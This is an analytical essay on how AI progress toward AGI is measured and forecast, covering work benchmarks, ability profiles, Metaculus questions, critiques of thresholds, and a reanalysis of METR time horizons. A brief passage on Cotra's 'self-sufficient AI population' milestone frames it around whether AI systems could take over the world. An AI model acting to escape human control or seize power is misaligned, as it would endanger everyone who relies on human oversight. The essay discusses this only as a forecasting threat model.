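MIT's high percentages reflect a lower standard as well as shorter tasks. "Minimally sufficient" work may be enough for an internal summary but not for a contract. An employer who needs the quality of a good professional would find MIT's share too optimistic. The Remote Labor Index might seem too pessimistic to an employer who now gets such work done badly or not at all.

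GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the instructions and files a worker needs, but employees often have to find out what a client wants, ask colleagues for missing information and notice when the original request is wrong. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it less context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that improves on such tests to become more useful in practice, but argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

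### Extending the measurements

Mertens and colleagues project that AI will reach success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, if recent trends continue and the work only has to be minimally sufficient. Success rates were 60% in mid-2024 and 70% five quarters later. A rough check that extends this growth at a constant rate in log-odds, the scale METR uses for its curves, gives a similar figure of about 93% by mid-2030.

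The forecast depends much more on the growth rule when the starting share is low. The next table extrapolates the Remote Labor Index from its October 2025 and July 2026 scores in two ways. The first adds the same number of percentage points each month, and the second adds the same amount of log-odds each month, which produces an S-shaped curve.

| Growth rule | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
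|---|---|---|
| Same number of points each month | May 2028 | August 2030 |
| Same log-odds each month | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Two scores can't show which rule is right. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly on GDPval, which favours the first rule. But a straight line also fits the middle of an S-shaped curve well, and the Remote Labor Index was still near the bottom of its range, where such a curve bends upwards.

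None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will reach Davidson's 20% mark. His total covers all cognitive work, weighted by pay, including the thinking that electricians and nurses do on the job. All four measures leave out most of that work. He instead used a rule of thumb based on economic value. People earn about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so AI that could readily add $500 billion a year could automate about 1% of cognitive tasks. GATE sets its starting share in a similar way, by finding the level of automation that would justify what the world now spends on computing. Both methods use data that cover the whole economy, but those data also reflect how quickly firms adopt AI and how much investors expect from it.

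## Scoring AI ability by ability

No list of paid tasks covers every job, so some researchers build ability profiles, which score AI on the mental abilities people use in nearly all jobs. A forecaster can then estimate when each weakness in the profile will disappear.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on the theory of human intelligence behind the definition.

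Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory grew out of a century of research on test results. Psychologists give many people many tests, then use factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Someone who is good at one vocabulary test is usually good at others, which suggests a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face, at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

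Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", where 100% means AGI. They divided each domain into narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has five branches worth 2% each. The tasks resemble those in tests for people.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
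| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
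| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly pick out the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. A third of that gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. GPT-5 still couldn't store new memories, so users had to explain the context again in each conversation. Both models got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up.

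A straight line through the two total scores, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025, reaches 100% around the start of 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all, so on their own past trends they would never reach full marks. Two models are too few for a serious forecast either way, but the separate scores show that the 2029 date depends on progress in areas where there had been none. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year of their paper.

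The framework is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so it won't become obsolete when one test gets too easy. But two people can give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and think readers can judge whether a grader was reasonable. They also acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

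### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that earlier tests don't compare AI with people rigorously enough or cover all of human cognition. Their paper comes from Google DeepMind, and its authors include Morris and Legg, who also worked on the levels of AGI. It describes eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
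- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties because each requires several basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a domain, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

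Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on a variety of tasks for each faculty. The questions should stay private so that developers can't train a model on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
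3. Calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

This method gives a separate percentile for each of ten abilities, with no total score. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 5% at learning, and its low learning score would mean that it lacked human generality. The method compares AI with the general educated population, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the relevant skill.

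A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would be more consistently capable than a typical adult. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is still well below half.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and give no scores for real ones. They thought existing tests weren't good enough, partly because many are public and few cover learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition.

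### What the competition produced

To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The launch post, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to submit their tests.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entrant's test of planning, which asks models to schedule employees' shifts. Ordinary software can find the best possible schedule, so the test scores each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with that schedule. The models averaged 81.5 on small schedules and 28.6 on large ones.

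| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 was far ahead of Opus 4.6 on medium schedules but well behind it on large ones. A single score for executive functions would hide that difference.

Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won a prize for executive functions. One of its two designers explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that the rules change partway through, so players have to notice and adapt. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and it kept building even after calling this a "critical mistake". In a battle game, another model found the best matchup on its third turn but wasted about ten more turns checking alternatives it had already tried. All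 five human testers found the battle games easy.

GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the four $25,000 grand prizes, according to the nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The piece also relays complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was AI-generated.

The competition produced new tests, but a DeepMind-style profile also needs human scores. The scheduling test compares models with a mathematical optimum, and five testers are far too few to represent the adult population.

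In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another test, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Reliability matters for a profile because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

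### One number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, by contrast, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch assumes that a single underlying capability explains much of why some models score higher than others. Nobody can observe that capability directly, so Epoch infers it from the scores.

The method comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Each question has a difficulty, each student has an ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. For AI, whole benchmarks can take the place of questions:

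**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))**

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by human completion time, while an item-response model estimates it from the pattern of scores. The table shows an invented example with *a* = 1.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Inferred ability |
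|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 2 |
| B | not taken | 50% | 4 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 4 |

Models A and B never took the same test, but each can be compared with C, which took both. B did as well as C on the hard test, so it would probably score about 88% on the easy one, far above A. This method lets researchers compare models from different years even after the older benchmarks become too easy to be useful.

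The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The zero point and unit size are conventions, as on the Celsius scale, and nothing in the calculation marks a particular value as AGI.

Someone could add a human reference point by giving people the same benchmarks, but they would have to choose which people, because a typical adult and a research mathematician would score very differently on advanced mathematics. The AI Futures Project instead relates the index to AI companies' revenue, which gives forecasters a target but doesn't define general intelligence.

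An index also won't show that a model lacks an ability if none of the benchmarks test it. A model with no long-term memory could keep scoring higher by getting better at mathematics and programming. But an index gives forecasters a long series of comparable scores, while Hendrycks and colleagues' framework started with two models. The two approaches are compatible, since Burnell and colleagues suggest using item-response models to calculate each faculty's score.

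### Do human tests work on machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in machines. Someone who can reorder a written list of numbers can normally reorder a spoken one too, so psychologists can treat both as signs of good working memory. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound, so the type of input seems to matter more for it than the human category of "working memory".

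GPT-5's trouble with images and sound lowered its scores in vision, hearing, working memory and speed. Fixing this one technical weakness could therefore raise the total AGI score much faster than the past trend suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities separately instead of inferring them from one another. They treat passing a particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient for having an ability, and recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. These precautions make the framework a reasonable checklist of what educated adults can do, but they don't justify grouping the abilities into ten domains for a machine or weighting the domains equally.

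The same paper cites two 2024 studies that found many AI capabilities rise closely with the computing power used in training. If they all rise together, that favors a single index over ten separate domains. But every model could still share a gap despite this trend, and both models in the table above scored zero for storing memories.

Burnell and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about how AI works by judging only what a system can do. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines and note that AI already has abilities people lack, such as perceiving its surroundings with lidar. They consider their list of faculties a starting point and plan to revise it.

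### Tools in place of missing abilities

Developers can often work around a model's weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make AGI seem closer than it is. They argue that rereading the record takes a lot of computation and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context, and that searching a database can't replace learning from private experience.

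Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it. They admit that tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up historical events online is being tested on its ability to search, not its memory. They would at least give the same tools to the people the system is compared with.

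The whole-system approach makes more sense for predicting what AI will be able to do. An employer won't care whether an assistant remembers last month's meetings or reads good notes about them, as long as it uses the information correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right that notes won't be enough for long projects. METR's results can't show whether they are, because models often finish tasks much faster than people and start each attempt from scratch.

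Under the whole-system approach, a better note-taking tool could raise a memory score without a change to the model. Anyone forecasting that AI will score 90% on memory by 2028 therefore has to specify which tools the AI may use.

### From test scores to useful work

Employers use ability tests partly because there is evidence that people who do well on them tend to do well at work. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, Turn Bench's co-designer points out that little such evidence exists for language models. He thinks the link weakens as a test becomes less like the job, and he doesn't claim that his own games predict practical performance. He also worries that a low score may reflect a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability.

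Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their score as a direct predictor of automation. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some kind of real work (a system that can't plan, for example, would struggle with long projects), but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. They also recommend testing AI on the work itself, and cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples of such tests.

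The two types of measure gave very different results in October 2025. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale of abilities, while the best AI system on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. A project usually requires several abilities, so a system can fail it because it lacks one. Fixing one weakness might therefore make many more projects possible, or none if another weakness still blocks them.

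## Keeping a dated event, or rejecting thresholds altogether

An ability profile shows which weaknesses remain in an AI system, but not when AI will change anything people care about. Some forecasters therefore still prefer to predict the date of a single event. Some critics instead argue that no threshold of ability is worth forecasting, whether people call it AGI or Level 3.

### Why some forecasters keep a single event

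A question with fixed wording makes forecasts from different years comparable. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was June 2028, and by late October it was September 2027. If the rules stay the same, a change like that comes from the forecasters. METR's time horizons can also change because the tasks change. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR measured it on a new suite.

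Predicting a dated event also commits forecasters to a claim that can turn out badly wrong, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A prediction that AI will "keep getting more capable" will be right almost whatever happens. Graded forecasts can be just as precise as dated ones, but a forecaster with several scales can always point to the one that moved as expected.

Forecasting a date for AGI can make sense even if the term is as vague as critics say. A driver 500 miles from Chicago can sensibly say that the city is a day away, and whether "Chicago" means the first suburb or a particular street only matters near the end of the trip. Arguments over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI are therefore to be expected at this stage, and they don't make the forecasts of ten years ago meaningless.

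The comparison works if the vague part of the trip is short. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for the "first general AI system" covers eight and a half years, so a one-year dispute over which model qualified would hardly matter. But the dispute could last much longer. According to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Some experts still forecast it for the middle of the century.

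The best argument for a dated event is that some events change the speed of later progress. If AI takes over AI research, progress could become much faster, and a trend fitted to earlier years would no longer hold. Kokotajlo made this point to Ngo in 2023, in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo guessed that the task length t in his t-AGI scale would grow tenfold every year and a half. He started from one second, which meant six or seven years until AI could stay on course over several days.

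Kokotajlo expected t, the time people need for the tasks AI can do, to grow slowly at first and then accelerate. He thought that once AI could do nearly all intellectual tasks that take people 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, it would be automating large parts of AI research and would reach 10,000 seconds in less than a year. He would still measure t's growth, but he would use it to estimate how much time was left before it "goes critical". The sign to look for was automation speeding up AI research. His later work on the automated coder takes the same approach.

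Kokotajlo also conceded that his forecast and Ngo's wouldn't differ much until it was nearly too late to act on the difference. This is a weakness of relying on a graded trend alone, because people who agree on every measurement so far can still disagree completely about the next two years.

But even the automation of research may not happen at one clear moment. The share of work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose over six months, and OpenAI grades its models' capacity for self-improvement in levels. The Random Archivist says in a personal blog post, *2027*, that OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" on that scale in November 2026.

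### What the best-known questions ask

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. For "weakly general" AI, one system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
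- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms

The conditions for the "first general AI system" are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives them in full:

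- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try

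The system has to be a single integrated one that can, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress with the model car. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts would settle the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by performance in jobs rather than on tests. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asks its panel how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, in what year.

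| Question | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | – | 2047 | – |

The first two rows show Metaculus forecasts on 26 October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May survey that produced the others. The institute's dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't moves the experts' even-odds date from 2050 to about 2057, although combining two medians is only approximate.

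The definitions probably account for much of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's "first general" system and the experts' AGI. An AI could pass Metaculus's four tests, none of which takes people very long, and still be worse than a good professional in hundreds of occupations. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics, which is behind other areas of AI, and too lax because it requires no long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also differ, and Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI.

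The Turing test has a similar problem. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* points out that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or high costs.

Exact rules can tie the date to something unimportant. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari condition for weakly general AI was still unmet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the other three conditions to three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but the question requires one system to meet them all. Newer models could probably meet all three, so the date may now depend on when someone gets a leading model to play an old video game under the required conditions. Anyone who reads "September 2027" as a forecast of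 a turning point in history has misunderstood the question, and some of the 1,800 forecasters may have made the same mistake by answering with their own idea of AGI in mind.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better wording wouldn't help. They argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because nothing in particular happens when AI reaches it.

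Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb affected the war and world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no level of ability has special significance, so there is no moment of arrival to observe, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently the next day.

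Their example is an improved version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat everyone. It might outperform people on enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, but it would probably fail badly at many real jobs, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience.

AI affects the economy only when people use it widely. Companies have to build useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt laws. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and it was revolutionary because it continued for so long. As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers also move to others, so "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI, keeps changing.

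Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to power. They don't expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work in the field and their knowledge spreads quickly. They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has, which depends on the access and authority people give it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people could no longer keep control.

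They see the continuing argument over definitions as a symptom of this problem. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the same system could have large or small effects depending on how people use it. In their view, people can identify a system as AGI only in retrospect.

Events since then fit part of the argument. Huang announced AGI in March 2026 and again in September, and neither announcement required anyone to act. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* reports that he has also called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He would rather ask whether AI does useful work and makes money, a standard that suits his company because it sells the chips. But announcements without a definition are poor evidence about thresholds. They show that the word "AGI" has no immediate effect,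 and leave open whether some specific ability would.

### The same objection to levels

This argument also applies to five thresholds if people read the levels as forecasts of impact. A forecast of "Expert AGI by 2032" doesn't include an estimate of how many accountants will lose their jobs that year. Morris and colleagues associate that level with mass job losses, but predicting those losses requires a separate forecast of adoption.

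If Expert AGI arrives in 2032 and widespread use takes between two and 20 years, the main effects could come anywhere from around 2034 to around 2052. A better forecast of the technology might remove a year or two of uncertainty, but 18 years of uncertainty about adoption would remain. This objection applies less to Davidson's automation share, which counts only tasks that organisations could profitably automate within a year if they made it a priority, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most organisations won't make it one.

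Scores can overstate impact for reasons other than slow adoption. Naam found a gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's own research tasks, and reluctance to adopt AI can't explain much of it, because OpenAI is among the most eager users of AI. He attributes the gap to benchmarks leaving out much of the messiness of real work.

### What supporters of grading can answer

Supporters of grading can accept most of this. If ability grows without a sudden jump, that is a good reason to use a scale. Supporters also don't have to claim that a given level of ability produces a given effect. Ability limits what adoption can achieve, since a firm can't automate its audits with a system that can't do them. A forecaster can predict ability first and then, separately, how fast people will use it.

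Identifying AGI only in retrospect is not a serious problem for forecasting, because forecasters always score predictions after the outcome. They do need to agree beforehand on what they will look for, and a measured ability is easier to specify than what counts as "transformative".

The more important disagreement is about how long adoption takes, which may differ greatly between industries. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies face few rules about how they do research, and they are already trying to automate as much of it as possible. The history of electricity is a poor guide to an industry that is the first to use its own product. AI could therefore speed up its own development while most hospitals and law firms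 are still testing it.

This reply is strongest for software research. Cotra extends it to chip factories and the rest of the supply chain, where a delay of only two years seems optimistic because companies have to build and test physical equipment.

### Dating several milestones

Cotra tries to avoid the word "AGI" but still forecasts dates. She proposes a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair buildings, mine quartz for silicon and manufacture new chips. In early 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

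She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Someone interested in wages would choose a different event. The commenter on the Samotsvety forecast suggested economic growth or AI's share of the economy's inputs.

Both suggestions partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they depend on how AI is used as well as what it can do. An AI that could run a power plant doesn't make the AI population self-sufficient if people still run all the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly and wants people who disagree to say so.

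Other forecasters already separate their milestones. Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when a model would first complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, a point on METR's scale. The experts' median forecast was 2030 for that milestone and 2050 for AGI. If the model appears on time, that won't mean AGI is close by the panel's definition. If it's late, the forecasters will find out long before 2050.

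Comparing several forecast dates can also expose contradictions that no single date would reveal. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Their median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for the first general AI system. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that superintelligence will probably arrive before general AI. However, medians from different groups don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. The general AI question also requires a robot to build a model car, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

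Each extra milestone needs its own rules for deciding when it has been reached, and even with a concrete milestone this can be unclear. Cotra expects a period in which robots and AI do most of the work in the supply chain and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are still necessary.

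## Whether human time is a valid single scale

A milestone such as "eight-hour software tasks at 80% success" uses a person's working time to indicate how hard a task is for AI. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR presumes that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* supports this with evidence that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. AI agents also seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for each step.

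That evidence came from software and reasoning tasks. Human time can serve as a single scale for AI progress only if it also means the same thing at every length and an hour of one kind of work is about as hard for AI as an hour of another.

### A flat stretch in the scale

In October 2026 two Berkeley statisticians, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in two ways.

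Their simpler method replaces the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces:

**log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)**

Here t is human time, and f converts it into difficulty for AI. The function f can curve but never decreases, so longer tasks are never easier on average. METR assumes the special case in which f is a straight line.

The other method uses item-response theory, as Epoch's Capabilities Index does. It gives each task its own difficulty, which combines a prediction from the task's length, an adjustment shared by similar tasks, and an adjustment specific to that task. It also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and only length mattered. Six attempts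 at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six different tasks.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods on held-out tasks. They divided the tasks' 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. Both methods predicted better than the straight line in all 12 comparisons, which all used proper scoring rules. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to rule out chance.

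The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model that completes half of the three-minute tasks can complete almost half of the 30-minute ones, so a small gain in ability extends its horizon from three minutes to 30. Success rates fall much faster between 30 minutes and five hours, so a model has to improve far more to achieve another tenfold increase.

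Nguyen and Fithian distinguish predictiveness (how well human time predicts AI success) from comparability (whether the same multiple of human time means the same gain in ability everywhere). Human time predicts AI success well across METR's whole suite but poorly among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, so horizon gains in that range aren't comparable with gains elsewhere.

The analysis assumes, without testing, that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a model's ability, and that human time means the same thing for every task. The human times are also imperfect, since METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

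### What the flat stretch does to a forecast

A bend in the scale can mislead a forecaster. Suppose AI ability grows steadily, fast enough to double the horizon every four months on most of the scale, but each doubling between two and 30 minutes requires only a fifth as much improvement.

| Growth in the horizon | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 2.7 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 13.3 months |
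| 5 hours to 50 hours | 13.3 months |

A straight line fitted from three minutes to five hours would show a hundredfold increase in 16 months, or a doubling every 2.4 months. Extending it would put a 50-hour horizon eight months away, when it is more than 13 months away. The forecast would be too early even though AI progress never slowed down.

METR's published trend is probably less distorted than this. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). A model's ability score depends on its results on every task, so the flat stretch has a limited effect on it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the task lengths on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential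 growth METR observed.

The main uncertainty in a forecast is therefore at the long end of the scale. Predicting when AI will reach a one-month horizon requires extending the trend in ability and then converting it into human time, which depends on how difficulty rises beyond METR's longest tasks. Those tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the curve stays straight beyond them. The next table keeps the four-month pace from the example and changes only the steepness of the curve.

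| Difficulty added by each doubling above 30 hours | Time to go from 30 to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| half as much as below 30 hours | 5 months |
| the same | 10 months |
| twice as much | 20 months |

Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last because long projects have much in common. They are in effect predicting that the curve will flatten again.

Gregory Lewis doubts that any current measure of AI has equal units the way a temperature scale does. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), he points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress. This follows because the estimated horizon more than doubled. A logarithmic chart avoids this strange conclusion, but the flat stretch shows that equal distances on it aren't equal gains in ability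 either.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

Correcting the curve for software wouldn't make it valid for other work. When METR compared several fields in July 2025, it found that time horizons grew at similar rates in some of them but differed greatly in length. In video understanding, however, human time correlated only weakly with AI success, and METR itself questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure there, as Nguyen and Fithian report. One likely reason is that a person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video whether the question is about the colour of a car or the motives of the characters.

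Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI that could do hour-long software tasks half the time hadn't automated much shorter jobs, such as writing emails. One reason is that AI's time horizon, the human time needed for tasks it completes half the time, varies enormously between kinds of task. The essay reports that on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. If length determined difficulty, that score would imply a horizon of less than two minutes, under a thirtieth of the horizon for software. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

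Those scores are out of date. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that AI has become much better at using computers, though the two versions of the test may not be comparable. The earlier example still shows that one generation of AI can have horizons of minutes, an hour and days at the same time.

The MIT worker evaluations raise a different problem, because human time predicted AI success poorly in them. When length has little effect on success, the time horizon becomes extremely sensitive to small improvements. Suppose a model's success rate at its old horizon rises from 50% to 60%:

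- If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4, as it did for Opus 4.5, the model's horizon doubles.
- If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the horizon becomes about 17 times as long.

Success at that length improves by the same amount in both cases. A forecaster comparing doubling times across fields could therefore mistake a weak link between length and difficulty for extraordinarily fast progress. In fields where the link is weak, forecasting the success rate directly makes more sense.

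### Work that requires judgment

Even within software, METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which limits the need for value judgments. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of limited resources, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin also criticizes the group of people METR timed as small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

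METR checked whether these differences matter by roughly rating how "messy" its tasks were. According to Todd's *The most important graph in AI*, AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is good evidence that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least within METR's suite. But none of the tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding may not extend to it.

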